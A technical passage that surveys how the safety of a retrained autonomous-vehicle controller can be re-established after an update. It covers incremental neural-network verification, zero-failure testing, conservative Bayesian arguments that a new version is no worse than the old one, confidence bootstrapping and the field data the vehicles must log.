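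The method can succeed because the old sets are usually larger than necessary. In one of Cheng and Yan's examples, the range of permitted inputs grows slightly. A rough calculation then gives 12.4 as a neuron's largest value, above the old limit of 12. An exact calculation for the same small part of the network gives 6.2, so the rest of the proof still applies.

Cheng and Yan tested the method on a one-tenth-scale car with a network that chose the car's next waypoint from a camera image. They fine-tuned the network four times in succession. Verifying a new version took between 4 and 38 per cent of the original time. These times cover only the slowest of the parallel checks, so the saving in total computing may be smaller. They kept the weights of the convolutional layers fixed and verified only the layers after them, so the proof did not cover the step from pixels to image features.

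A second kind of proof, called branch and bound, divides the problem into cases. Many networks use neurons that output zero when their input is negative and pass the input on otherwise. If the verifier cannot prove the statement directly, it picks one such neuron and treats the two possibilities separately. It keeps splitting until it has proved every case or found an input that violates the statement. The number of cases can double with each neuron it splits, so choosing the right neurons matters.

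*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) describes a program, IVAN, that saves the sequence of splits from the old proof, removes those that helped little, and starts the new proof from the rest. IVAN still has to prove every case for the new weights, so a poor starting point slows the proof but does not make the result wrong.

IVAN was tested on image classifiers and aircraft collision-avoidance networks after their weights were rounded to 16 or 8 bits, a common way of making a network run faster. The average speed-up from IVAN was 2.4 times for the classifiers and 3.8 times for the collision-avoidance networks. One hard problem took 1.7 seconds instead of 75.5. Coarser rounding reduced the speed-up, which on the smallest classifier was 4.4 times with 16 bits and 2.0 times with 8.

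They then changed every weight in the classifiers at random. With changes of 10 per cent, four of the five networks took longer to verify with IVAN than from the beginning, because the old splits no longer suited them:

| Method | Network size | Change | Speed compared with starting again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and Yan | Layers after the convolutional ones | Fine-tuning in small steps | 2.7 to 24 times |
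| Ugare and colleagues | 300 to 9,508 neurons | Weights rounded to 16 or 8 bits | 2.4 or 3.8 times on average |
| Ugare and colleagues | 512 to 9,508 neurons | Every weight changed by 2% | 1.3 to 2.0 times |
| Ugare and colleagues | 512 to 9,508 neurons | Every weight changed by 5% | 0.6 to 1.6 times |
| Ugare and colleagues | 512 to 9,508 neurons | Every weight changed by 10% | 0.6 to 1.05 times |

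Ugare and colleagues consider even the 2 per cent change larger overall than the changes from rounding or fine-tuning. Reuse is therefore plausible after a light update, but much less so after six months of new data have altered the whole network. IVAN also works only if the old and new networks have the same structure, so it cannot be used after a layer is added.

*Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Olive, a program that first checks the cases most likely to contain a violation. On 1,445 problems from 15 altered networks, Olive was clearly faster than IVAN when the new network broke the rule and about as fast when it did not. A team could use it to reject bad versions quickly.

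Reusing proofs may not save time even when the network stays the same. In *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) studied proofs of many related statements about a single network, using networks of 1,400 to 8,448 neurons. An existing reuse method ran at 0.86 to 1.91 times the speed of separate proofs. It worked badly when different statements left different neurons undecided, because one stored result could not cover them all. Their own program, which first tests a small sample and turns reuse off if it is unlikely to help, was on average 1.13 times as fast as the existing method.

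Another option is to prove that two versions give nearly the same output for every input in a range, which *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) calls equivalence verification. If the old steering command was always at least 2 degrees inside its limit and the new one differs by at most 1 degree, the new command is also within the limit. This suits an update that only makes the network smaller or faster, but an update meant to change the vehicle's behaviour will usually fail the test.

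Even the largest of these networks has fewer than 10,000 neurons. Zheng and colleagues describe severe difficulties in scaling formal verification to the large general-purpose models that developers are now building into vehicles and robots. The proved statements are also narrow. Many show only that small changes to the pixels of one image will not alter the network's answer, which does not establish that the network recognises a parked lorry. Incremental verification can replace many tests for a small controller with a precise specification, but it can currently support only a small part of the safety argument for a driving network.

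### What a statistical demonstration costs

Without a proof, the team can estimate the new version's probability of failure on demand from tests. Suppose it starts with no prior evidence and sees no failures in n independent demands. If the true pfd were p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. For 95 per cent confidence that the pfd is at most p, this probability must be no more than 0.05:

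(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The last step uses the approximations ln(0.05) ≈ −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p. To claim 1 failure in 10,000 demands, the team therefore needs about 30,000 demands without a failure. If one failure occurs, the team needs about 47,000 in all.

Here, "95 per cent confidence" means that a system worse than the claim would have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing the test, not that the claim has a 95 per cent probability of being true.

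The RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied the same calculation to road deaths. As Zhao, Robu and colleagues recount, it used a US rate of 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles for human drivers in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that automated cars are at least as safe, the required distance is:

3.0 / (1.09 × 10<sup>−8</sup>) ≈ 275 million miles

The cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a single fatality. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

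The calculation assumes that the risk per mile stays constant, so it applies to one version in unchanging conditions. Jackson and colleagues observe that changing the code invalidates the accident statistics. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, consider a possible exception. If an unchanged safeguard largely determines the accident rate, assuming that the rate stays constant through small updates may be a reasonable first approximation. They do not extend this to a thoroughly retrained component.

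### The limit on demonstrating extreme reliability

Some systems have to be far more reliable than a human driver. Aviation requires at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting this requirement would still have about a 10 per cent chance of such a failure over 30 years.

They asked what an observer with no prior knowledge could conclude after a system has run for t<sub>0</sub> hours without failing. If the failure rate is constant, their answer is:

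probability of running another t hours without failure = t<sub>0</sub> / (t<sub>0</sub> + t)

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, it has an even chance of failing within the next 1,000. To have an even chance of lasting another billion hours, it must first run for a billion hours without a failure, which would take about 114,000 years on one machine.

A shorter test is enough only for an observer who already has good reason to trust the system. If the target is an even chance of lasting a million hours and the test lasts 1,000 hours, the observer must in effect believe before the test that the system meets the target. A good development process does not justify a belief that strong. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer who starts with no opinion of a process and sees all ten of its products meet their targets should still allow a 1 in 12 chance that the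 next one will fall short.

Finding and fixing faults has the same limit. In one command and control system, the estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Frequent faults appear early, and the remaining ones take longer and longer to find. In a study of some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

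Littlewood and Strigini conclude that better statistics cannot solve the problem, because there is too little evidence to analyse. They suggest designing systems so that no piece of complex software has to be that reliable. They cite, for example, guidance for the British nuclear industry that no one should assume a probability of failure on demand below 1 in 10,000 for safety-critical software. Plants that need greater reliability have to add separate safety mechanisms.

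A runtime safeguard can play this part for a learning controller. Suppose the delivery vehicle may fail on at most 1 demand in 100,000. Demonstrating this for the whole vehicle would take about 300,000 failure-free demands after every update. If assessors put the probability that the safeguard has any fault at 1 in 100, then Littlewood and Rushby's bound allows the controller to fail on up to 1 demand in 1,000, which still takes about 3,000 failure-free demands to show after each update. These demands must be a fresh random sample from the operational profile, so the fixed scenarios do not count towards them. A team that releases an update every month would need a new sample every month, unless it could justify counting some of the old version's record.

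## Counting the old version's record towards the new one

Suppose version A of the delivery vehicle has handled 100,000 demands without a failure when the team retrains its controller and produces version B. The zero-failure calculation doesn't count A's record towards B, so the team has to start counting again from zero. IEC 61508, an international standard for the functional safety of electronic systems, likewise accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions of use. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, object that this discards useful evidence, because a small change can ruin a system's reliability but rarely does.

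A's record is a sample of A's behaviour, so it supports a claim about B only if the assessor has some reason to think B is at least as safe as A. Several industries accept such reasons informally. The FDA clears many medical devices because they are "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, and French railway law requires a changed system to be "globally at least equivalent" to the old one. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, expressed this kind of argument mathematically and calculated how much it can support.

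### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference starts from a prior distribution, which gives a probability to every possible value of the pfd before testing. The assessor multiplies each probability by the chance that a system with that pfd would have produced the observed test results, then rescales the products so they add up to 1.

Justifying the prior is the hard part. An assessor may have good grounds for being 90 per cent sure that the pfd is at most 1 in 100,000, but rarely has grounds for specifying a complete probability distribution. Choosing a distribution for mathematical convenience can add confidence that no evidence supports.

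In conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), which Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues introduced in 2011, the assessor specifies only the few beliefs they can justify. The result is the worst conclusion given by any prior consistent with those beliefs.

Suppose the vehicle may fail on at most 1 demand in 10,000. From experience with similar systems, the assessor is 90 per cent confident that B meets a stricter engineering goal of 1 in 100,000. The worst prior puts the 90 per cent exactly at the goal and the other 10 per cent just above the requirement. A B that was much worse than the requirement would probably fail during testing, so the most dangerous case is one that only just misses it. After n clean demands, meaning demands without a failure, the confidence that B meets the requirement is:

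0.9 × (1 − 10<sup>−5</sup>)<sup>n</sup> / [0.9 × (1 − 10<sup>−5</sup>)<sup>n</sup> + 0.1 × (1 − 10<sup>−4</sup>)<sup>n</sup>]

For 10,000 clean demands this gives 95.7 per cent. Given the assessor's beliefs, this figure is the probability that the claim is true, unlike the confidence level in the zero-failure calculation.

### The "no worse than existing system" argument

Littlewood and colleagues add a belief that connects the two versions:

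probability that (pfd of B ≤ pfd of A) = c

In one of their examples, the assessor is 99 per cent confident that A's pfd is at most 0.001 and 90 per cent confident that B is no worse than A. They calculate the largest expected pfd for B that these beliefs allow. B's expected pfd is its pfd averaged over the assessor's uncertainty, and it equals the probability that B fails on its next demand.

Before any tests on B, the calculation is simple. The first belief may be wrong with probability 0.01 and the second with probability 0.10, so both are right with a probability of at least 0.89. If both are right, B's pfd is at most 0.001. In the remaining cases, the worst possibility is that B fails on every demand:

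0.89 × 0.001 + 0.11 × 1 ≈ 0.111

Based on these beliefs alone, the assessor must allow for B failing on one demand in nine. Tests quickly rule out a system this bad, and the worst-case expected pfd falls to 0.0051 after 10 clean demands and to 0.00104 after 1,000.

After 1,000 clean demands, the worst prior puts the doubtful 11 per cent at a pfd of about 0.002. A system that bad has a 13.5 per cent chance of passing 1,000 demands, compared with 36.8 per cent for one with a pfd of 0.001. The expected pfd is therefore:

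(0.89 × 0.368 × 0.001 + 0.11 × 0.135 × 0.002) / (0.89 × 0.368 + 0.11 × 0.135) ≈ 0.00104

The argument needs strong confidence both in the old system, A, and in the claim that the new one, B, is no worse. If the assessor had 1 per cent doubt about A and only 1 per cent confidence that B is no worse, the worst case would still be that B fails on every demand, no matter how many tests it had passed.

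### The floor, and how possible perfection removes it

More testing hardly improves the result. After 10,000 clean demands, the worst-case expected pfd is still about 0.001, and it can never go lower. Being certain that B is no worse than A does not help either.

This floor exists because the assessor has said only that A's pfd is at most 0.001. A's pfd could be exactly 0.001, and B could be exactly as good as A. Clean demands shift probability from worse values to better ones, but the assessor has not assigned any probability to values below 0.001. The worst prior therefore puts none there, and clean demands cannot raise a probability that starts at zero.

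To remove the floor, the assessor has to say how good A might be. For sufficiently simple software, this can include some confidence that it is perfect, with a pfd of zero. If the assessor thinks A has a 50 per cent chance of being perfect and is 90 per cent confident that B is no worse, there is at least a 40 per cent chance that both are perfect. A perfect system passes every test, so each clean demand makes this possibility more likely. Littlewood and colleagues give these worst-case values for B's expected pfd, with the other beliefs unchanged:

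| Clean demands on B | No belief in perfection | A perfect with probability 50% | A perfect with probability 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0051 | 0.0047 | 0.0042 |
| 1,000 | 0.00104 | 0.00036 | 0.000061 |
| 10,000 | 0.00100 | 0.000037 | 0.0000061 |

A simple, proved safeguard might be perfect, which nobody could reasonably claim of a large driving network. If the safeguard keeps the vehicle safe whatever the controller commands, it does so for both A and B, and the assessor doesn't need to judge whether retraining improved anything. With a 99 per cent probability that the safeguard is perfect, the same method gives a worst-case expected pfd of about 0.0000037 after 1,000 clean demands on B. As with Littlewood and Rushby's bound, the claim of perfection has to cover the sensors, the brakes and everything else the safeguard relies on.

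A detailed distribution for A's pfd lowers the floor but does not remove it unless the assessor is certain that B is no worse than A. Littlewood and colleagues assumed a distribution for A with an average pfd of about 0.001, and 90 per cent confidence that B is no worse. The floor was then 0.000105, and after 100,000 failure-free demands the worst case was 0.000135. The floor has this value because there is a 10 per cent chance that A's pfd is below 0.000105, and the worst prior assigns all of the 10 per cent doubt about B to those cases.

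### Why A's distribution is an optimistic prior for B

An assessor who is certain that B is no worse than A might use A's distribution as the prior for B. This is cautious before any tests, since it gives B no credit for being better, but it becomes optimistic once B has passed some tests.

Suppose A's pfd is equally likely to be 0.0001 or 0.01. If we use this as B's prior, 1,000 demands without a failure almost rule out 0.01, since a system with that pfd has only a 0.004 per cent chance of passing them all. B's expected pfd falls to about 0.0001.

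Suppose the developers' changes would reduce a pfd of 0.01 to 0.001 and leave a good system unchanged. B is then never worse than A. But a B with a pfd of 0.001, which is still not good enough to use, has a 37 per cent chance of passing all 1,000 test demands, so the tests no longer rule out the bad case. B's expected pfd after the tests is about 0.00036, more than three times the first estimate.

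Littlewood and colleagues proved that the shortcut is never more pessimistic than their worst case, and the gap can be large. For one distribution with an average of about 0.001, the worst-case expected pfd after 100,000 demands without a failure is 0.000026, while the shortcut gives 0.000009.

### When a better record for A lowers confidence in B

So far, A's record has affected the calculation only through the assessor's beliefs about A. Salako and colleagues included the record directly, along with B's own tests, and asked how confident an assessor can be that B meets a required pfd.

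Suppose the assessor is 90 per cent confident that A meets the goal of 1 in 100,000, equally confident that B does, and 95 per cent confident that B is no worse than A. The requirement is still 1 in 10,000. By Salako and colleagues' results, the worst prior consists of four cases:

| Probability | A's pfd | B's pfd |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 5% | Zero | Just above 1 in 10,000 |
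| 5% | Just above 1 in 10,000 | Just above 1 in 10,000 |
| 5% | Fails on every demand | 1 in 100,000 |

If B has handled 10,000 clean demands, the confidence that it meets the requirement depends on A's record as follows:

| Clean demands on A | Worst-case confidence in B |
|---|---|
| None | 95.7% |
| 1 | 95.4% |
| 20,000 | 96.8% |
| 100,000 | 93.9% |
| 500,000 | 22% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.2% |

If the old version, A, handles a single demand without failing, that rules out the case in which A always fails. The new version, B, is good in that case, so ruling it out slightly lowers confidence in B. As A handles more demands without failing, it becomes less likely that both versions narrowly miss the requirement, and confidence in B rises.

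Confidence in B falls again beyond about 20,000 clean demands. A system that fails on 1 demand in 100,000 has only a 0.005 per cent chance of handling a million demands without a failure. A record that long is therefore evidence that A is even better than its goal, and in the worst prior this happens only when A is perfect and B is inadequate.

Salako and colleagues found the same effect in a road-testing example. The car may have at most one fatal event per 100 million miles, and the assessor is 90 per cent confident that it meets a goal 100 times stricter. Without evidence from A, B needs 75.5 million miles without a fatality to reach 95 per cent confidence. If the assessor is 95 per cent confident that B improves on A, A's record helps most at about 460 million fatality-free miles, and a longer record makes the result worse.

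They expect readers to object that no sensible person believes B must be inadequate if A is excellent. They reply that the assessor has said nothing to rule that out. An absurd worst case may mean that the assessor left out relevant knowledge or translated the evidence into mathematics wrongly. It may also be the extreme end of a range of quite plausible priors, in which case the assessor cannot dismiss it just because the result is unwelcome. They also warn against trying several forms of belief and keeping the one that gives the best result, which they call unethical and dangerous.

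### Unconditional improvement

Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, identify knowledge that is often missing. An assessor can be 95 per cent confident that the new version, B, is no worse than the old version, A, for either of two different reasons.

One reason is that B comes from a better development process. If someone picked one system from each process at random, the one from the better process would be no worse in 95 per cent of pairs. But A may be an unusually good product of the older process, and the better A turns out to be, the less likely B is to match it.

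The other reason is that engineers made B by improving A itself, for example by adding a protection. B then starts from whatever quality A has, and learning that A is excellent gives no reason to doubt the improvement. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues call this unconditional improvement. If φ is the assessor's confidence in the improvement, the condition is:

probability that (pfd of B ≤ pfd of A), given that A's pfd lies in I, = φ for every interval I

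This excludes the troublesome prior in which all the doubt about B falls on the cases where A is best. Under the new condition, confidence in B increases steadily with A's clean record and approaches a limit:

confidence in B → φ(1 − ε)<sup>n</sup> / [φ(1 − ε)<sup>n</sup> + (1 − φ)(1 − p)<sup>n</sup>]

Here p is the required pfd, ε is the engineering goal and n is the number of clean demands on B. With φ = 0.95, p = 10<sup>−4</sup>, ε = 10<sup>−5</sup> and n = 10,000:

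0.95 × 0.905 / (0.95 × 0.905 + 0.05 × 0.368) ≈ 0.979

The assessor's confidence in B can therefore approach about 97.9 per cent as A's record of failure-free operation grows, but any real record is finite and supports less. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues proved this limit and left the full solution for finite records to later work.

The benefit is greatest just after the change, when B has little record of its own:

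| Clean demands on B | Confidence from B's tests alone | Limit with unconditional improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 95.0% |
| 1,000 | 90.8% | 95.4% |
| 10,000 | 95.7% | 97.9% |
| 30,000 | 99.3% | 99.6% |

B needs about 26,600 clean demands to reach 99 per cent on its own, and about 18,300 with unlimited support from A. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues point out that B would in theory need no operational tests if a regulator asked for only 95 per cent. The decision would then depend almost entirely on φ. A's record cannot strengthen φ, because under this condition the chance that B is an improvement does not depend on how good A is.

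### Whether retraining meets the condition

The clearest example of unconditional improvement is an added safeguard. Suppose B consists of A and a new, independent monitor that can stop the vehicle and never causes a failure itself. B can then fail only on demands on which A would also have failed:

pfd of B = sum of the probabilities of the demands on which B fails ≤ sum of the probabilities of the demands on which A fails = pfd of A

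This holds regardless of which demands those are and how often they occur. The assessor's remaining doubt is about mistakes in the design or the analysis, such as overlooking false alarms, which can make B fail on a demand that A would have handled.

Salako and colleagues describe several other kinds of evidence for improvement, some of which support only the weaker claim:

| Change from A to B | Claim it can support | Main source of doubt |
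|---|---|---|
| New system built to the same requirements by better methods | Ordinary confidence in improvement | A may be unusually good, or B unusually poor |
| Known faults removed from A | Unconditional improvement | A fix can introduce a worse fault |
| Independent monitor added to A | Unconditional improvement | The monitor can cause failures |
| Same system moved from deliberately difficult tests to normal use | Unconditional improvement, if the testers know which demands are harder for the hardware | The testers may have misjudged which demands are difficult |
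| Off-the-shelf product moved to a use that seems less demanding | Ordinary confidence in improvement | The new use may be harder for this product |

Retraining can introduce new failures even when it appears only to remove known faults. The retrained version in the earlier regression example introduced 20, so its failures were not a subset of the old version's, and the argument used for an added monitor does not apply.

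Unconditional improvement requires the chance of improvement to be the same however good A is. This can hold even if B's failures are not a subset of A's, but retraining can easily break it. Suppose retraining removes half of A's failures and adds new ones with a total probability of 0.0001 per demand. If A's pfd is 0.01, B's is 0.0051, about half as large. If A's pfd is 0.0001, B's is 0.00015, which is worse. A long clean record suggests that A has few failures left to remove, so the update is more likely to do harm.

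The claim has to cover the whole vehicle, including its imperfect monitor. After retraining, Terrosi and colleagues' simulated car crashed less often than before when it drove alone, but more often than before when it drove with its monitor. An assessor who is 95 per cent confident that the controller has improved therefore cannot claim the same confidence for the controller and monitor together. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues also note that developers may change an autonomous vehicle to improve its performance, and that such a change gives no reason to expect the vehicle to be safer.

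The team could make a stronger case by showing that no type of hazard has become more frequent and that the monitor covers each type as well as before. It would still need evidence for the value of φ. Salako and colleagues suggest looking at how often similar changes have reduced safety. If none of 59 earlier releases had done so, and those releases were a fair sample, the zero-failure calculation would give 95 per cent confidence that at least 95 per cent of releases do not reduce safety. At one release a month, 59 releases would take almost five years. The team would also need to know whether each release had raised the pfd, which is as hard to establish as the pfd itself.

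For bug fixes, Littlewood and colleagues suggest 50 per cent as a cautious value for φ, since programmers are more likely to improve a program than to make it worse. With that value, the limiting formula gives only 71 per cent confidence after 10,000 clean demands on B. That would not help the team, which can claim 95.7 per cent from B's own tests and its confidence in the engineering goal.

### Popov's objection: one rate hides changing conditions

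All these calculations use a single failure probability for each version. Popov (2025) argues in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic* that this is the wrong model for a vehicle, because its accident rate depends on where and when it drives.

Popov's alternative is a multivariate model that estimates a separate accident rate for each operating condition and weights it by that condition's share of driving. New miles in each condition update the expected shares, while the accidents and accident-free miles in a condition update only that condition's rate.

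In an invented example, five cars drive 500 miles in total without an accident. They spend much more time in the most dangerous condition than the assessor had expected:

| Operating condition | Expected share of miles, before → after | Expected accidents per 1,000 miles, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% → 23% | 6.6 → 4.7 |
| 2 | 10% → 22% | 2.5 → 2.2 |
| 3 | 40% → 25% | 1.3 → 1.2 |
| 4 | 30% → 18% | 2.0 → 1.9 |
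| 5 | 10% → 13% | 2.5 → 2.1 |
| All | 100% | 2.29 → 2.45 |

The estimate improves in every condition, but the overall expected rate rises because the mix of conditions has become more dangerous. With the original mix, the overall rate would have fallen to 1.95. A single-rate model uses only the total of 500 clean miles, so its estimate improves.

Popov also argues that CBI can be optimistic. In the example, the assessor's prior confidence that the car has at most 1 accident per 1,000 miles is 2.8 per cent. After the 500 clean miles, CBI still gives 2.8 per cent, but the multivariate model gives 2.3 per cent. For a limit of 2 accidents per 1,000 miles, Popov reports 54 per cent for CBI and 36 per cent for the multivariate model.

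The second comparison exaggerates the difference. Popov's calculation applies the 41 per cent prior confidence to a rate of at most 1 per 1,000 miles, but that confidence was in a rate of at most 2 per 1,000. When it is applied to the correct rate, CBI gives 41 per cent. That is still more optimistic than 36 per cent, so the objection holds, though the difference is smaller.

CBI can become extremely pessimistic when accidents happen. If the five cars have two accidents in the 500 miles, its confidence that the rate is at most 2 per 1,000 miles falls to 0.003 per cent, while the multivariate model gives 34 per cent. CBI's worst prior assumes that a car within the limit is nearly perfect, with only one accident per 100,000 miles. Such a car would almost never have two accidents in 500 miles, so the data seem to show that the car is outside the limit. In a 2026 talk, Popov said the models differ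 little when there are no accidents, but described CBI as too "brittle" for practical use once accidents occur.

A fleet's average can also hide differences between vehicles. Popov (2025), in *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)*, warns that a manufacturer could meet an average target by concentrating on common conditions, leaving some passengers at much higher risk. Popov proposes combining each car's own mix of conditions with accident rates learned from the whole fleet. With the 500 accident-free miles, the expected rate would be about 2.6 accidents per 1,000 miles for a car that drove 45 of its 100 miles in the most dangerous condition, and 1.9 for a car that drove only 7 miles there.

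### What CBI's authors can reply

CBI's conclusion is guaranteed to be the worst case for the stated beliefs and model. The basic model assumes a constant pfd, so the guarantee does not cover a large change in driving conditions. Littlewood and colleagues, and later Salako and colleagues, treat such a change like a new version and require the assessor to state how confident they are that the new conditions are no more demanding than the old ones. In Popov's example, the share of the most dangerous condition more than doubles, so the assessor would have no grounds for high confidence.

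Littlewood and colleagues give a case in which this belief was wrong. Engineers reused the inertial platform of Ariane 4 in Ariane 5, believing the new rocket would be no more demanding. The first Ariane 5 was lost in 1996.

This reply works only if somebody records the conditions and notices when they have changed. Popov asks why an assessor with such detailed records would not use them in the calculation itself.

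Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, had already dealt with a related weakness, which is that the usual formulas assume demands are independent. A car that drives for hours on an empty motorway may succeed on one demand after another because they are all easy. Their model adds a second unknown, λ, the probability that a failure on one demand is followed by a failure on the next. If λ is greater than the pfd, successes and failures come in clusters.

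In the extreme case, where λ is 1, the system either passes every test or fails every test. A system with a pfd of 1 in 10,000 then has a 99.99 per cent chance of passing any number of tests, so a million clean demands provide no more evidence than one. The assessor only has to state a probability that the demands are independent, and CBI finds the worst case.

Salako and Zhao applied this to a nuclear protection system with a required pfd of 1 in 10,000, and gave clustering a 5 per cent probability. Confidence rose over the first clean demands and then fell. They proved that confidence eventually falls to zero if the assessor gives clustering any non-zero probability. A very long clean run becomes a sign that the tests were too easy or that the testers missed some failures. Their preliminary results suggest that some prior confidence in perfection greatly reduces this effect, as it does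 with the floor.

This work answers part of Popov's objection because it allows for the possibility that a vehicle built up its record in easy conditions. But Salako and Zhao acknowledge that their model cannot represent software updates or conditions that change periodically, such as seasonal weather. The model also does not use data on where the vehicle drove.

On excessive pessimism, Salako and colleagues explain that they focus on records without failures because engineers usually fix a safety-critical system after a failure and reassess it from scratch. This is reasonable for a nuclear protection system that should never fail in its lifetime, but less convincing for a large fleet of vehicles, which will have some accidents even if it meets its target.

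The multivariate model requires the assessor to supply a complete prior for the accident rate in every condition and another for the mix of conditions, a requirement CBI was developed to avoid. Popov also assumes that the rates in different conditions are independent and accepts that this may be hard to justify. If the same perception fault causes accidents in rain and at night, an accident in rain should also raise the estimated accident rate at night. Popov could not find field data detailed enough to test the model.

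The surprising result in the example also depends on treating the test miles as evidence of future use. The assessor's initial view of the mix counts as only 100 miles of evidence, so the 500 test miles easily outweigh it. If the team had sent the cars into dangerous conditions to test them harder, the model would wrongly raise its estimate of how often customers will drive there. The team would have to update the accident rates from the tests and estimate the mix separately, from the routes the vehicles will drive in service.

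## Relaxing re-validation as field evidence accumulates

A team that releases a new controller every month cannot spend years testing each version. It can instead install each version on a few vehicles and extend its use as long as they drive without accidents. Many developers already do this informally. To do it safely, the team has to decide beforehand how much future driving an accident-free record justifies and which events will require the full set of tests again.

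### Confidence bootstrapping

In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) call this process "confidence bootstrapping" and calculate how fast it may go. They ask how likely the fleet is to get through a limited future period, such as the next year, without a mishap, rather than trying to prove an extremely low accident rate. A mishap can be any event the assessor chooses, from a fatal crash to a breach of the safe envelope.

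The assessor has to justify one belief, the probability P that the system has no fault that could cause a mishap. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, showed that after T clean demands, the worst-case probability of F more clean demands is the lowest value of:

[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)<sup>T+F</sup>] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)<sup>T</sup>]

Here q is the pfd the system has if it is faulty. Nobody knows q, so the assessor uses the value that gives the lowest probability of no failure in the future period. A very bad system would probably have failed already, and a nearly perfect one is unlikely to fail soon, so the worst value lies in between. If P is 0.9 and the future period is five times as long as the past one, this lowest probability is 94 per cent.

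For long records, the result depends only on P and the ratio of future to past operation. Bishop and colleagues call the longest future period that meets the required confidence the "confidence horizon", and write it as k times the past clean operation. Their table gives the P an assessor needs for each k:

| k | For 90% confidence of no mishap | For 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
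| 1 | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 3 | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| 5 | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 10 | 86% | 93% | 99% |

In one of their examples, a manufacturer builds vehicles for a simple, enclosed site such as a mine. P is 92 per cent and the required confidence is 95 per cent, so k is 5. Five pilot vehicles run for 24 months without a mishap, for a total of 120 vehicle-months and a horizon of 600. Five vehicles would take ten years to use that up, but the factory then starts adding ten vehicles a month, and the growing fleet would use it up in about ten months. If the factory adds only three vehicles a month for the first year, the horizon never drops below 15.4 months. In both cases the horizon grows again as the larger fleet adds operation without mishaps.

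When vehicles join at a constant rate, total operation grows with the square of time. After t months of production, the horizon h therefore satisfies (t + h)<sup>2</sup> = (k + 1)t<sup>2</sup>, which gives:

h = (√(k + 1) − 1) × t

With k at 5, one clean year supports about another year and five months.

For cars on public roads, nobody can plausibly claim a high probability of zero faults. Bishop and colleagues instead assume 80 per cent confidence that the accident rate is at most one in 100 million kilometres. Over the first million kilometres, a rate that low adds about 1 per cent to the risk, so they treat it as zero. If the required confidence is 90 per cent, k is 3, so each accident-free vehicle-month supports three more. The developer can run one test car for a month, three for the next month and nine for the month after. If those 13 vehicle-months are accident-free, they support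 39 more, or 4.3 months with nine cars.

### What the horizon assumes

The calculation assumes that neither the vehicle nor its use changes, and that past demands are a fair sample of future ones. Failure-free driving in summer is therefore weak evidence of safety in winter, and a single test car cannot sample every region where the fleet will drive. If a vehicle receives frequent updates, the method works only between them, unless the team can show that the new version is no worse than the old one.

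It also assumes a perfect record, because a single accident proves that the system has a fault and reduces the horizon to zero. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable early in a fleet's operation. If the true rate is one accident in 100 million kilometres, the chance of an accident in the first 100,000 is about 0.1 per cent, so an early accident is a strong warning sign. The chance rises to about 10 per cent by 10 million kilometres and about 50 per cent by 70 million. Even an acceptable fleet will then start to have accidents, and the method no longer helps.

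The horizon is also zero before any vehicle has driven, so the first stage depends entirely on earlier evidence. If P is 80 per cent, the assessor accepts up to a 20 per cent chance that the system will eventually cause a mishap.

In a talk, *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), Philip Koopman, who works on autonomous-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that bootstrapping on test exposure puts other road users at undue risk, and that phased releases of updates have the same problem. He concludes in the slides, *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), that such schemes "won't work the way you hope they will". He proposes bootstrapping instead on the safety case, the structured argument and supporting evidence that a system is safe for a stated use.

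Koopman is right that a clean record cannot justify the stage that produces it. The horizon limits how many vehicles are on the road if the assessor's initial belief is wrong, but people near those vehicles still bear the risk. A team should therefore use the horizon to slow a release that its other evidence already supports. The team also needs records that show whether the claims in its safety case hold in service.

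### What the vehicles must record

An assessor has to be able to separate one version's behaviour from another's, and one kind of error from another. The log therefore needs:

- the version and settings of the controller and the safeguard at every decision
- the operating conditions, such as road type, speed, weather and light
- every intervention, with the proposed command, the executed command and the sensor data that preceded it
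- whether the intervention was needed, and how the reviewer decided
- every hazard the monitor missed, including those that did no harm

Salako and Muhammad cite a large US field trial of connected-vehicle warnings as a precedent. The vehicles recorded data ten times a second, with synchronised video. Analysts later added details such as road layout, lighting and weather, and classified the warnings as valid, false or missed.

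Missed hazards are the hardest to find because they trigger no alarm. Zhao and colleagues point out that neither the vehicle nor a supervising driver may recognise a dangerous situation that ends well by luck. If the monitor misses a hazard once in a million decisions, a reviewer who checks 10,000 random "allow" decisions has only a 1 per cent chance of finding a miss. Reviewers will find more by checking "allow" decisions that came just before hard braking, a very small gap or a swerve by another road user. They can also run a slower, more accurate detector on the stored sensor data.

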